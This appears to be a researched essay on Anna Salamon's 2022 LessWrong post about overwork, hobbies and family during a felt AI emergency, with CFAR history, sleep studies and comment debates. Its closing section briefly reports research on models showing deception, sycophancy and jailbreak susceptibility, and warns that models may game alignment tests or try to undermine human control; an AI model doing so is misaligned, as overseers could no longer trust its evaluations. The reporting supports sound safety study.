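# Anna Salamon on what a felt AI emergency should and should not change

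## Who is Anna Salamon, and why did she write about emergencies in 2022?

Anna Salamon helped build the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California nonprofit that runs retreats on thinking and making decisions better, and she led it for much of its history. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she asked which parts of ordinary life a person should give up because of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Various people had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She concluded that most people should not do this, because the emergency might last for years and nobody knew well enough how to end it.

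The essay appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Many of its readers also belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. By then Salamon had spent fourteen years among these people, and the essay is based partly on what she had seen and done in that time.

### From AI risk to CFAR

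Salamon began working on AI risk in 2008, because so few others did. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), a long, partly autobiographical fundraising post, she estimates that the whole field then amounted to perhaps five full-time equivalents, spread over some twenty people. She recalls that they worked very hard and felt cut off from almost everyone else, because most people could not take in the danger and had to be saved without understanding it. In 2009 she told herself that she could cut corners, because she would need to keep this up for only about five years, maybe ten, before she became a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, in the comments under her essay, she wrote that she still did not think her part was negligible.

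Her first employer in the field was the organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on making advanced AI safe. CFAR grew out of it. In *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Issa Rice and Vipul Naik quote a New York Times article according to which Yudkowsky kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk or dismissed it, and Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about that. Salamon herself emphasises community, saying that she took up CFAR in 2012, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people who worked on AI risk a place where they would feel less alienated. In both accounts, AI risk was one reason CFAR was founded, although the organisation officially favoured no particular cause for its first few years.

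CFAR's main product was a residential workshop that cost $3,900 and lasted four days or more. A few dozen guests attended a full timetable of classes on reasoning techniques and talked late into the evening. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), Salamon counts about sixty such retreats between 2012 and 2020. Total attendance was roughly 1,900, counting people again each time they returned. CFAR's home page gave the number of workshop alumni as 909 in July 2017, according to Rice and Naik.

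Most of CFAR's donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. A good part of the workshop fees came from effective altruists, who were more willing to pay because they had heard that a workshop would make them better at effective altruism.

Salamon made the connection explicit in December 2016 in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She argued that AI safety was limited less by its number of supporters than by how well the people involved could think together. CFAR would therefore try to improve thinking among the fairly small groups that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It would look for machine-learning students and researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" willing to work seriously on how thinking works.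 She told a reader who asked that the public workshops would continue, partly because an independent rationality community was worth having and partly because CFAR still needed the revenue.

Some readers disliked the change. One warned that an explicit AI safety aim would put even stronger pressure on guests to accept the community's view of AI, when they ought to think the question through for themselves. In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) described Salamon's change as a move from neutrality to a partial focus on AI safety. Salamon objected in the comments that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential ...", though she admitted that she had not yet found a way to say this clearly. Her later account of CFAR is largely about how one of these two aims crowded out the other.

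At the end of 2016, Salamon moved from executive director to president. In 2018, CFAR and MIRI began jointly running workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. They held eight workshops in the first year. CFAR paused its work in June 2020, during the pandemic, and did not resume regular workshops until 2025.

### Urgency at CFAR and MIRI

In her December 2025 post, Salamon writes that throughout this period she was "scared about AI risk, all the time", and adds, "I was in an emergency." At workshops she tried to put the fear aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She therefore thought the guests most worth noticing and inviting back were those who had the mathematical or computing skills for AI safety work and thought somewhat like MIRI. Next came people likely to donate, organise the alumni or spread the group's culture. People who knew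 how to make things, or who did research in a way new to everyone at CFAR, did not rank high, and she was "too tired to really see or care".

The staff suffered too. Salamon writes that many of them worked sixty or more hours a week, and that their social relations with the surrounding community became distorted. Many instructors had a very hard time between 2013 and 2020, and she compares them to a touring band: they traveled constantly, did emotionally intense work, and had to carry on even when exhausted. Colleagues also used CFAR's psychological techniques on one another. Salamon now considers that dubious when the person "helping" has a stake in the project the colleague is supposed to try harder at.

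Salamon is recalling events from five or more years earlier, in a post that asks for money for a new CFAR and contrasts it with the old one, so her account may be somewhat exaggerated. But most of it reflects badly on Salamon herself, and one of her harshest critics agrees with an important part of it. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was for a long time its curriculum director, commented under the September 2025 announcement that certain staff had their own agendas, often undeclared, which could make a participant's interests a low priority. He thought that more than 95% of participants had no such problem, but he still advised his friends and family to stay away from the new workshops. His complaint is about motives and duty of care, and he preferred not to give details. Salamon, not Sabien, mentions urgency. In a footnote to the same announcement, she writes that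 fear and urgency "helped create tricky dynamics" at CFAR, and she names the 2022 essay as the place where she dealt with some of this.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had described the effects of urgency from a more junior position in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalls that "timelines", estimates of how long until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, grew shorter around her in 2017. A prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. Taylor says this sped up social life and made MIRI secretive. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when AI would arrive, arguing that discussing the question openly would bring AI closer.

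Taylor reports much less about working hours. MIRI put little time pressure on her, and she recalls only "vaguely" that CFAR's employees had too much to do around workshops. If her memory is right, urgency at MIRI did more to restrict what people could say than to lengthen their days. The post is also contested. Much of it deals with mental breakdowns in and around the two organisations, including her own, and a psychiatrist who commented on it blamed the influence of a separate circle of people. Taylor added several clarifications from Salamon to the post, but they concern other matters. In one, Salamon says that some people did hope to remake themselves into something like Elon Musk, but that CFAR usually accepted those who did not want to change.

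### The summer of 2022

By the time Salamon published her essay, alarm about AI had spread well beyond these two organisations. Yudkowsky had written very pessimistic posts in April and June, and machine learning was advancing fast. Ruby, who selected the essay for LessWrong's list of curated posts, wrote in a comment on it that over the previous six months people had shifted towards thinking that powerful AI would come soon and would very probably turn out badly, and that many now felt they suddenly had to do something. Ruby thought it was good to act but that people also had to stay sane, and recommended the essay for that reason.

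Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also read Salamon's post as a response to Yudkowsky's "recent doomy-sounding blog posts" and the machine-learning news, meant to stop the community from going too far.

Salamon answered that this might be so but that she had not consciously been responding to any of it. For "~5 or more years", it had bothered her that too few people in effective altruism had serious hobbies, and that many told her they could no longer enjoy simply being with friends, especially friends from outside these circles. Her example was a Saturday at the beach with some beers. Lack of time did not explain it, because people who had tried setting days aside found they could no longer get into the right frame of mind. She had been through it herself, "for many long years".

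Another reader, Howie Lempel, asked Salamon to put a number on how common this was. She could easily think of five people who had told her something of the kind unprompted, and whose names and details she remembered. She believed she saw the same pattern in perhaps twenty more, though with some guesswork. Some of them had mentioned trouble with hobbies and a nagging worry about wasting time, but had not connected the two aloud. Others had nodded and described their own experiences after she suggested the pattern, so she had to interpret what they said and may have primed them. Five clear cases among one person's acquaintances cannot show how widespread the loss is or that worry about AI caused it, but they do make it believable that her concern was older than the panic of 2022.

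Around 2008, Salamon and some others had tried to work out what they could hope to see if they drew many people into AI safety. By 2022, the money available had reached the highest of those hopes, and the number of people who cared was at the level she had then called "pretty good". But she had also imagined people who would make films, try many kinds of science and engineering, and learn about the world at large, while watching for clues about AI and staying ready to act when a promising chance came up. Far fewer of them had appeared than she had hoped, and she wanted to know why. She therefore saw a lost hobby as a loss to AI safety as well as to the person who had given it up.

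This is also why some of the praise made Salamon uneasy. As she read the comments, she began to suspect that people were upvoting the essay to take a stand against burnout in general. She uses "burnout" more broadly than its medical or occupational sense, to mean working hard at the expense of one's long-term resources and capacities. She wanted an argument about causes that others could check piece by piece, not a rallying cry, and she feared that such an argument would be hard to have about anything the community held sacred.

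Others in the same circles had already written about rest and overwork. At the top of her essay, Salamon names a related post, *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, by Raemon, who works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Raemon argues that slack, meaning time and attention not committed to any task, gives people room to notice what they would otherwise miss, which matters most on problems that nobody knows how to solve. Salamon mentions two other influences only in her comments. Ben Hoffman's *Sabbath hard and go home* presents the Jewish Sabbath as a kind of alarm, because a person who finds it impossible to keep a weekly day of rest may be living in a permanent emergency without having noticed. Andrew Critch wrote *Fun does not preclude burnout* after watching friends in effective altruism burn out while enjoying themselves. He warns that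 enjoying work does not protect people from burnout, and gives addiction as the obvious counterexample to the idea that it does.

Salamon published the essay on 18 July 2022. Ruby curated it, and LessWrong later included it in "Best of LessWrong 2022", the site's retrospective selection for that year. Salamon did not present it as research. A note at the top gives its epistemic status, the LessWrong term for how far an author stands behind a text, as a "possibly annoying mixture of straightforward reasoning and hard-to-justify personal opinions". The opinion she found hardest to justify was her dislike of seeing people set aside their hopes for love and children because of AI.

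## When does an emergency justify giving up sleep, savings or hobbies?

In the more straightforward part of the essay, Salamon sets out two principles for emergencies in general before she turns to AI. One concerns how long an emergency lasts, and the other concerns how well anyone knows what to do about it.

### How long the emergency lasts

People can often get more of one thing done now by using up something they will need later, which Salamon calls "borrowing from the future". Her examples are skipping meals or sleep, giving up exercise, housework or leisure, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the deadline. Someone with five hours to deal with a problem may do well to stay up, but someone who wants to do as much as possible about it over the next year will probably do better to sleep as usual tonight, because they would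 also have to work through the tired days that follow a short night.

She adds that each resource has its own time-scale, though she gives no figures. A person who skips lunch notices it the same afternoon, while credit card interest adds up over months. Friends may put up with a lot of neglect before they stop calling. Someone with a three-month deadline could therefore reasonably spend some savings and put off housework, but would still need to sleep every night.

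Sleep is the easiest item on her list to test, because researchers can control how much people get. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) describes an experiment from its authors' laboratory that kept healthy adults under supervision for 20 days. For 14 consecutive nights, the researchers randomly assigned 13 people to four hours in bed, 13 to six and nine to eight. Every two hours during the day, participants took a reaction-time test that counts lapses of attention, usually defined as responses slower than half a second. By the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day and the four-hour group 70, while the eight-hour group showed no significant increase over the two weeks. Both short-sleeping groups kept getting worse until they did as badly as people who had gone one to three nights without sleep. Their ratings of their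 own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, so they were largely unaware of how much their performance was still declining.

Recovering from a week of short sleep can take more than three full nights. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, then eight hours for three nights. Reactions in the five- and seven-hour groups slowed and then levelled off, and did not improve over the three recovery nights. The three-hour group got worse all week, then improved quickly after the first recovery night, but only to the reduced level of the five- and seven-hour groups.

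Both experiments support Salamon's example for anyone planning more than a few days ahead. The evidence on a single short night is less clear. Wüst and colleagues pooled 44 studies in *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024) because earlier findings were mixed. They considered the harm from chronic short sleep well established.

But a reaction-time test is dull, and tired people do worst at dull tasks. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* (Smithies, Toth et al., 2021) reviewed 14 studies of people in mentally demanding jobs who had slept badly for up to a week. On absorbing, complex tasks they usually performed as well as before, unless the task required them to shift their attention and revise what they had in mind. *Effects of six weeks of chronic sleep restriction with weekend recovery* (Smith,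 Wusk et al., 2021) followed 15 high-performing adults who had five hours in bed on weekdays and eight at weekends. Their vigilance and spatial orientation got worse, and the weekends did not restore them. Their working memory and abstract reasoning did not decline significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate decline. A tired researcher may therefore still work quite well on a familiar kind of problem but be slower to notice that it is the wrong problem, which would be a serious loss in a field where people do not yet know what they should be working on.

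Some people think sleeping less is worth it anyway. Alexey Guzey, in an essay that became popular on LessWrong, reports cutting his sleep from about 7.5 hours a night to just under six for 180 days. He calculates that this gives him 33 extra days awake a year and leaves him mildly sleepier. Feeling only mildly sleepy is weak evidence that he was unimpaired, since the laboratory volunteers also felt little worse while their performance kept falling. But Guzey is right to count the hours gained, and none of the laboratory experiments measured whether people get more or less done in total over a year. A little more sleep also doesn't help everybody. In a randomised trial, Bessone, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor*, got people to sleep 27 minutes longer a night for three weeks and found no detectable effect on their thinking or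 productivity, although short afternoon naps at work did help.

### How good the map is

Salamon's second principle depends on whether a person has an accurate "map", a model of which actions would fix the problem. She contrasts this with general-purpose capacities such as health, skills, knowledge and friendships, which help with many possible problems. She thinks people build these without particularly trying when they feel free to do as they like, for example by reading widely, taking up crafts, improving their homes and making friends.

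Her example of having a good map is a mortgage. If someone knows for certain that they will lose a home that matters to them unless they pay, it may make sense to work very long hours at a job that "leaves you stupid". They are giving up general capacities, but they know what they are getting in return. For someone without a map, the extra hours may achieve nothing, and the capacities they gave up might have been what the problem needed.

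A simple inequality, which is an illustration and not Salamon's own, makes the reasoning easier to check. Let p be the chance that the chosen path is right, s the progress that the sacrifice adds if it is, and c the value of the capacity lost, measured in the same units of progress. The sacrifice pays when

p × s > c

Suppose that s is 10 and c is 4. At p = 0.9, as with the mortgage, the expected gain is 9, so the sacrifice is worth making. At p = 0.2, the expected gain is 2, which is less than c, so the person ends up worse off on average. The break-even point is p = 0.4.

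Here c covers only what the capacity would have done for the problem itself, so it is larger for anyone who also values a friendship for its own sake. The narrower c is enough for Salamon's purpose, because she wants to persuade even readers who care about almost nothing except AI risk. A commenter called "cat from /dev/null" made the same point by splitting a person's goals into those for life before superintelligent AI and those for life after it. On this reading, Salamon argues that much of what appears to serve only the first group also serves the second.

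General capacities can also become more valuable when people don't know which path will work. Suppose only one of ten equally likely paths works, and committing fully to it gains 10 units. Committing fully to one without knowing which is right has an expected gain of 0.1 × 10, or 1 unit. A skill that adds 2 units on whichever path turns out to be right is worth twice as much, though someone who already knew the right path would gain more by committing to it.

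Salamon says that in an emergency, people without a map should mostly protect their general capacities "even if its time-scale is short", but this goes too far for the shortest emergencies. If a child goes missing in the evening, the neighbours have a poor map, since any given street is probably the wrong one. They should still search all night, because being well rested the next day will not help them find the child before morning. Over a few hours c may be close to zero, and then even a small p is enough. Salamon's claim holds only if general capacities have time to become useful before the emergency ends. Over two years a new skill or a friendship may well do so, so this limit matters little for AI unless the danger is very close.

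Salamon might object to using the inequality when a person's map of the situation is poor. She told Rob Bensinger in the comments that weighing one thing against another makes sense to her in short crises with decent maps, "But not the rest of everywhere." In other situations she wants to draw on something that comes before explicit reasoning, and she thinks leisure gets its power from this. She admitted that she lacked the right concepts to explain it. Part of her worry is that a person with a poor map does not know p or s either, and can talk themselves into almost any value for them.

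The commenter TekhneMakre argued that people who face a deadline and do not know what to do may have to get better at philosophy, because it can open up new ways to influence the outcome. TekhneMakre compared their situation to a software project built on the wrong theory of the program, where more programming does not help. Salamon likewise thinks it is futile to push harder on a bad plan. But TekhneMakre also warned that the philosophy that "happens by itself might be too slow", which is a problem for anyone who expects the missing ideas to turn up in the course of an ordinary life.

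### Telling a wake-up call from borrowing

An alarm can also lead people to look after themselves better. Salamon had heard from a friend with cancer, and read in strangers' accounts, that coming close to death sometimes makes people more aware of what matters to them, though she did not know how common this was. She suspected, without much confidence, that some people take up AI risk hoping for a similar "wake-up call" that will free them from habits and supposed obligations. If it works, they might find courage, try new things and pay attention to what happens, or settle small conflicts they had been avoiding. They might make friends now, in case they can't later, and attempt research that could produce a new insight rather than a predictable result.

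Salamon regards a real wake-up call as almost the opposite of borrowing from the future, and she suggests telling the two apart by how a person lives. After a real wake-up call, people are unusually good at maintaining their long-term capacities. They exercise, keep their home in a state that suits them, spend their free time on things that help them understand the world, and see through comfortable excuses. People who are borrowing may rely on stimulants, let their house become unpleasant to live in, say they have no time for exercise or textbooks, and seem to lack the energy to take an interest in anything new.

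The test is useful because a friend can apply it without judging anyone's motives. The friend does need to know how the person lived before, since people neglect their homes and their health for many reasons. The test may also reveal a problem only after much of the damage has happened.

Ben Pace described another attraction of emergencies when he reviewed the essay for LessWrong's "Best of 2022" selection. In a fire, every move is forced, so he faces no uncertainty or awkwardness and does not have to take responsibility for anything else. The essay made him notice that he was drawn to such situations even when they were not worth it. Someone who takes up AI risk for that reason wants fewer choices and is unlikely to use the alarm to reconsider how they live.

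### What follows for AI

Salamon called herself "pretty ignorant" about the time-scale. She would not have been very surprised if the most dangerous period had been only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Even a couple of years is far too long to go without proper sleep, and thirty years is most of a career. A commenter called Shmi compared the situation to a marathon of unknown length. Shmi wrote that sprinting would make sense if people knew they had five years to do ten years' work, but nobody knew how much work AI safety involved or whether it was achievable.

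Earlier in the same exchange, Salamon had told Shmi that even if AI came in about five years, giving up hobbies and deep interests would probably not help in most cases. Her conclusion rests more on the second principle than on the first, because she thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. Most of the people who were exhausting themselves on one particular path might therefore do at least as much good, even within five years, by building general capacities. She had seen effective altruists wear themselves out on more or less random machine-learning internships, and thought it was not worth it. She found sacrifice more plausible for the few people who had a better plan than most, though she had doubts even there. An accurate map would therefore change her advice more than a shorter forecast would.

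Salamon wants people to have many resources besides hobbies as AI approaches, and many of these belong to groups. She wants people to be able to trust one another's words, which requires honesty and practice at seeing each other get things right and wrong in different fields. She also wants them to have the integrity to reason well and tell the truth when they are afraid or in pain. She wants them to have experience completing projects, including with others, and counts films, books, buildings, software and experimental cities among these. She also lists deep scientific knowledge, engineering skill, an understanding of the wider culture, and "spiritual health", which includes being able to love, laugh, hope and form deep friendships.

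Two further items concern AI directly. One is time, by which Salamon means AI and chip manufacture being less advanced than they might otherwise be. The other is machine-learning skills and resources of all kinds. She notes some tension between the two, presumably because people can use the same skills to speed up AI.

Salamon favoured following advances in machine learning and doing "the obvious work and the obvious alignment experiments" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), as long as people could do this without using up their long-term capacities. She liked to see people push their limits on work that excited them, but disliked very long hours that dulled their ability to notice new things. She admitted that the two can be hard to tell apart. Bensinger thought many people needed something closer to the opposite advice, that they were asking too little of themselves.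 Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and too rarely attempt difficult or frightening things, but added that these are often the same people who burn out.

### What is an hour of leisure worth?

Pace's review was favourable, but when the essay first appeared he had questioned Salamon's assumption that people spend their time either building general capacities or pursuing some narrow goal. He suggested that most of daily life belongs to a third category, which he called "fucking around like you're a monkey". Seeing friends, hosting parties, texting and watching YouTube mostly make people happy for the moment and raise their standing in their own group.

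Salamon did not reply. Only two people did. A reader called lc found the comment very funny, and Bensinger said it might be what he would have written if he were better at putting his thoughts into words. Salamon's essay partly allows for the objection. She claims only that "much" of what people do builds capacities, especially when they feel free, and under her wake-up test, leisure counts if it helps a person understand the world. Elsewhere in the thread she said that chocolates and cartoons do not usually help.

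But if Pace is right about the proportions, Salamon's argument protects much less of ordinary life than it first appears. An evening of YouTube that is neither educational nor restful has a c close to zero, and giving it up could be worthwhile even with a poor map. Pace and Salamon also seem to disagree about friends, since Pace puts time with them in his large category and Salamon counts friendship among the things that make people capable. Nobody in the thread offered evidence on how much free time belongs in each category.

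A commenter called steven0461 responded to Salamon's old hope that people who cared about AI would also make films and try many kinds of science. If they do not, he wrote, it is because they think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, so she should show them otherwise. He asked what causal path would make an extra hour spent on Egyptology, motorcycle repair or fan fiction do more good than an extra hour spent thinking about AI risk. He could not understand why she seemed so uninterested in making that case.

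steven0461 had asked whether the motorcycle was useful, and only Vladimir Nesov answered. Nesov argued that individuals may properly live as they prefer, even with little thought of the changes ahead, as long as civilisation as a whole remains aware of those changes. This defends the motorcycle as part of a good life but doesn't address whether it was useful.

Salamon came closest to an answer in her replies to other people. She told a commenter called Buck that AI safety was still confused and its work often subtle, so it needed people who could notice small mismatches between what they were doing and what made sense, and who would turn back even if they lost face. She told Bensinger that hobbies can give people "glimpses of new bits of the universe". Together, these remarks suggest that leisure keeps people perceptive and that perceptive people choose better projects. Another commenter,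 Yitz, gave a small example. While keeping the Orthodox Jewish Sabbath, he had picked up a paperback at random, and it gave him an idea for an important problem that others might be neglecting.

She also told a reader, james.lucassen, that it is hard to stop "backchaining" (choosing every action by reasoning backwards from a distant goal) if the reason for stopping is that same goal. A person who studies Egyptology for the sake of AI safety may then miss the benefit. This could explain why she did not offer the calculation that steven0461 wanted, but it also makes her claim harder to test.

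The answer to his question depends on how much time someone already spends on AI risk. After fifty hours in a week, the next hour probably adds little, so Egyptology does not have to be very useful to be a better use of that hour. For someone who has spent no time on AI risk that week, Egyptology would have to be remarkably useful. Salamon was writing mainly about people who already work long hours on AI risk, but neither she nor anyone else in the thread tried to estimate after how many hours Egyptology becomes the better choice.

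## Is it worth burning out, or putting off a family, if time may be short?

Salamon wrote that she saw more burnout than she thought could be good for AI safety. Buck asked how much she thought would be best and, while stressing his uncertainty, suggested that the right amount might be high. He wrote that some people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work only 35. Such a person might do the most good on average by trying the 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. Buck found this especially plausible if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for example because many more people will want to join the field.

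### Sixty hours or thirty-five

A rough calculation, not Buck's own, helps in judging his case. At 50 weeks a year, someone who works 60 hours a week for two years and then quits has worked 6,000 hours. A colleague working 35 hours a week passes that total after about 3.4 years. But Buck was not assuming that everyone who tries 60 hours will burn out. Over six years, the colleague works 10,500 hours, while someone who keeps up 60 hours a week works 18,000. If people who try the longer week either quit after two years or last all six, it yields more hours on average when the chance of lasting is above 37.5%.

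The comparison also depends on how much more early work is worth than later work. If each year's work is worth 80% of the previous year's, the steady worker doesn't overtake the one who quit until the fifth year. If the figure is below about 65%, the steady worker never catches up.

All this assumes that every hour of work is equally productive. John Pencavel, in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), tested that assumption on records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. If Buck's hard worker also gained nothing from the hours above 56, two years would give 5,600 useful hours, which the steady worker would match in 3.2 years instead of 3.4. So this kind of fatigue changes the comparison less than the chance of quitting does. However,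 munitions factories could count a week's output, and their workers already knew what to make, so we can't tell from their records whether a tired researcher chooses worse problems.

Salamon agreed with Buck that people would probably produce more working 60 hours a week than 35 in an imaginable world where only a particular engineering project could affect AI safety and a person would matter to it for just a year or two. In the same reply, she extended this to "probably even five years", as long as people kept enough holidays and rest for new ideas to come up. She also thought the long week might feel saner in that world, since people who cap their hours may do so by shutting out how much the work matters.

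Salamon did not think the real world was like this. No single project made up most of AI safety, and the existing projects were short of managers as well as staff. Someone who just clears a hiring bar therefore adds only their advantage over the next candidate, or the advantage of an extra employee over a manager with more time. If they are not hired, they can still do something useful elsewhere. Salamon also expected most young engineers to be better at their jobs after two years, which would roughly offset the lower value of later work, and a research group would want veterans who knew its methods. She expected people averaging 35 hours a week to be better than people averaging 60 at noticing when a project had stopped making sense.

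She illustrated the last point with a friend's complaint about a gathering of prominent effective altruists. People there seemed to ask one another which of 30 organisations they worked for, then talk about the details of that organisation's plan. Everyone agreed that each organisation had at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world, which adds up to no more than 3% for all 30, yet hardly anyone was discussing the other 97%.

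Salamon did not object to someone trying a 60-hour week to see how it went, especially if the difficulty appealed to them. She objected to telling people that they would not matter after two years and might as well run themselves into the ground, although she admitted that she might be dodging Buck's question. Another commenter, Nisan, thought even the trial was unwise and recommended trying many jobs and teams, noticing which parts of the work give energy, and getting more done per hour. Buck replied that he agreed with much of what Salamon had said and might explain later where he still disagreed, but he did not do so in the thread.

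The disagreement is therefore mostly about what kind of work AI safety needs. Buck's argument applies well to someone with a well-defined job and a real chance of sustaining the pace, but it is weaker for someone who would have to wear themselves out to be the marginal hire on a project that may not matter.

### Love and children

Salamon gave Buck another reason to distrust long hours. She believed that people who work 60 hours a week for years often give up on important personal goals without noticing, and that this makes it hard for them to care sincerely about anything, including the work. In the essay she applies the same idea to romance and children. She fears that people who set aside their deepest goals because of AI risk damage their capacity to care in general.

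Salamon's evidence includes her own case. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait because of short timelines and her work on AI safety. She later fell into a "bleached out depression" that she attributes partly to this decision. She had consulted people she trusted beforehand, and when she checked with people again a few years later, the decision still seemed to have worked. If she is right about the cause, this kind of harm is hard to detect even for someone looking for it. That difficulty also means that a single account written in hindsight cannot establish that the decision caused her depression.

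Rob Bensinger was glad to see people pursue love and family, but he objected to treating AI and daily life as separate. Parents who save for their children's college fees, he wrote, should also look for ways to reduce the chance that AI kills them before they are old enough to go. He distrusted essays that link not worrying about extinction with words like "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the link. He added that for some people, making large life changes to prevent a catastrophe might be the psychologically healthy choice, and that they might be able to do good work before sorting out all their personal problems.

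The commenter "cat from /dev/null" doubted that working on AI risk is an efficient way to help one's own children. An expensive American college might cost $200,000 more than a state one over four years and be perhaps 10% better. Many people would gladly pay that much to cut the risk from AI by 10%, but they have no way to buy such a reduction. Bensinger answered that the length and happiness of a child's life depend mostly on whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well. That is compatible with the commenter's point. Suppose one person's career lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, but it would improve their own child's chance of survival by only one in a million. People who want children have good reason to want AI risk reduced, but that does not give most of them a reason to put off having children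 to work on it themselves.

Salamon accepted that there is only one world, but she thought much of the confidence in AI safety work was "belief in belief", meaning that people think they ought to believe the work helps without actually expecting it to. Some of this came from organisations that wanted loyal staff and from staff who wanted to advance. Even a sincere belief may not change what a person wants. She was therefore nervous when people said they would have children "after the Singularity" (once AI has transformed the world), particularly if they were near the end of their fertile years and everyone around them was saying the same. Part of them might understand this as giving up on children altogether.

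This changed Bensinger's mind about children, where he had found her view less convincing. He wondered whether he or people he knew were making the same mistake, and suggested that it could be wise to have children because an important part of a person needs it, even if that does nothing for AI safety. He did not feel that he was giving anything up by not having children himself. Salamon's claim, too, was about goals as deep as hers, and she said that these differ from person to person. Someone who has never much wanted children loses little by not having them. For someone who badly wants them, her worry applies most to a delay with no end date. Putting off a pregnancy for a year to finish a project is a different decision, although at forty even a year's delay can lower the chance of having a child.

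The exchange left out the child's interests. A later commenter, Sherrinford, pointed out that everyone had discussed children as a means to their parents' goals. Sherrinford also asked whether people who expect disaster within about eight years should have children at all, but nobody replied.

### Do her premises hold in December 2026?

In 2022, Salamon told Buck that AI was probably more than two years away, and probably more than five, though this was hard to know. She was right about the two years. Someone who started a two-year sprint when her essay appeared would have burned out by the summer of 2024, and a colleague working 35 hours a week would have worked more total hours than them by around the end of 2025.

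Her five years end in July 2027, and several forecasts now point to about that time or soon after. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI.

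These forecasters had changed their minds quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly, and the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, still gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Much of the evidence METR found most informative could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic also redacted most of it, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

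The recent record gives little reason to dismiss such forecasts as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters had expected too little. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If OpenAI's schedule slipped in the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

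This strengthens Buck's argument for someone starting now. He worried that a crowd of new people would make later work less valuable, and automated researchers could have the same effect much faster. By the end of 2027, someone working 60 hours a week will have worked about 3,000 hours, compared with about 1,750 for someone working 35 hours a week, who may not have time to catch up afterwards. But even a five-year timeline would rarely have changed Salamon's advice, which rested mainly on the lack of good maps.

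Researchers now know more about how to reduce some alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and compared scores on several benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, which took the agents about six hours on average.

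The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. Once someone has defined the fault and a way to measure it, AI can increasingly do the long hours of work, so people have less reason to burn out doing it.

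Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks can measure them, but many other alignment problems have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on those problems could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and a company could wrongly believe it had succeeded. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that models with good alignment scores may just have learned to game the tests.

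Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has the same difficulty with its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on the risk report alone, but if they are right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

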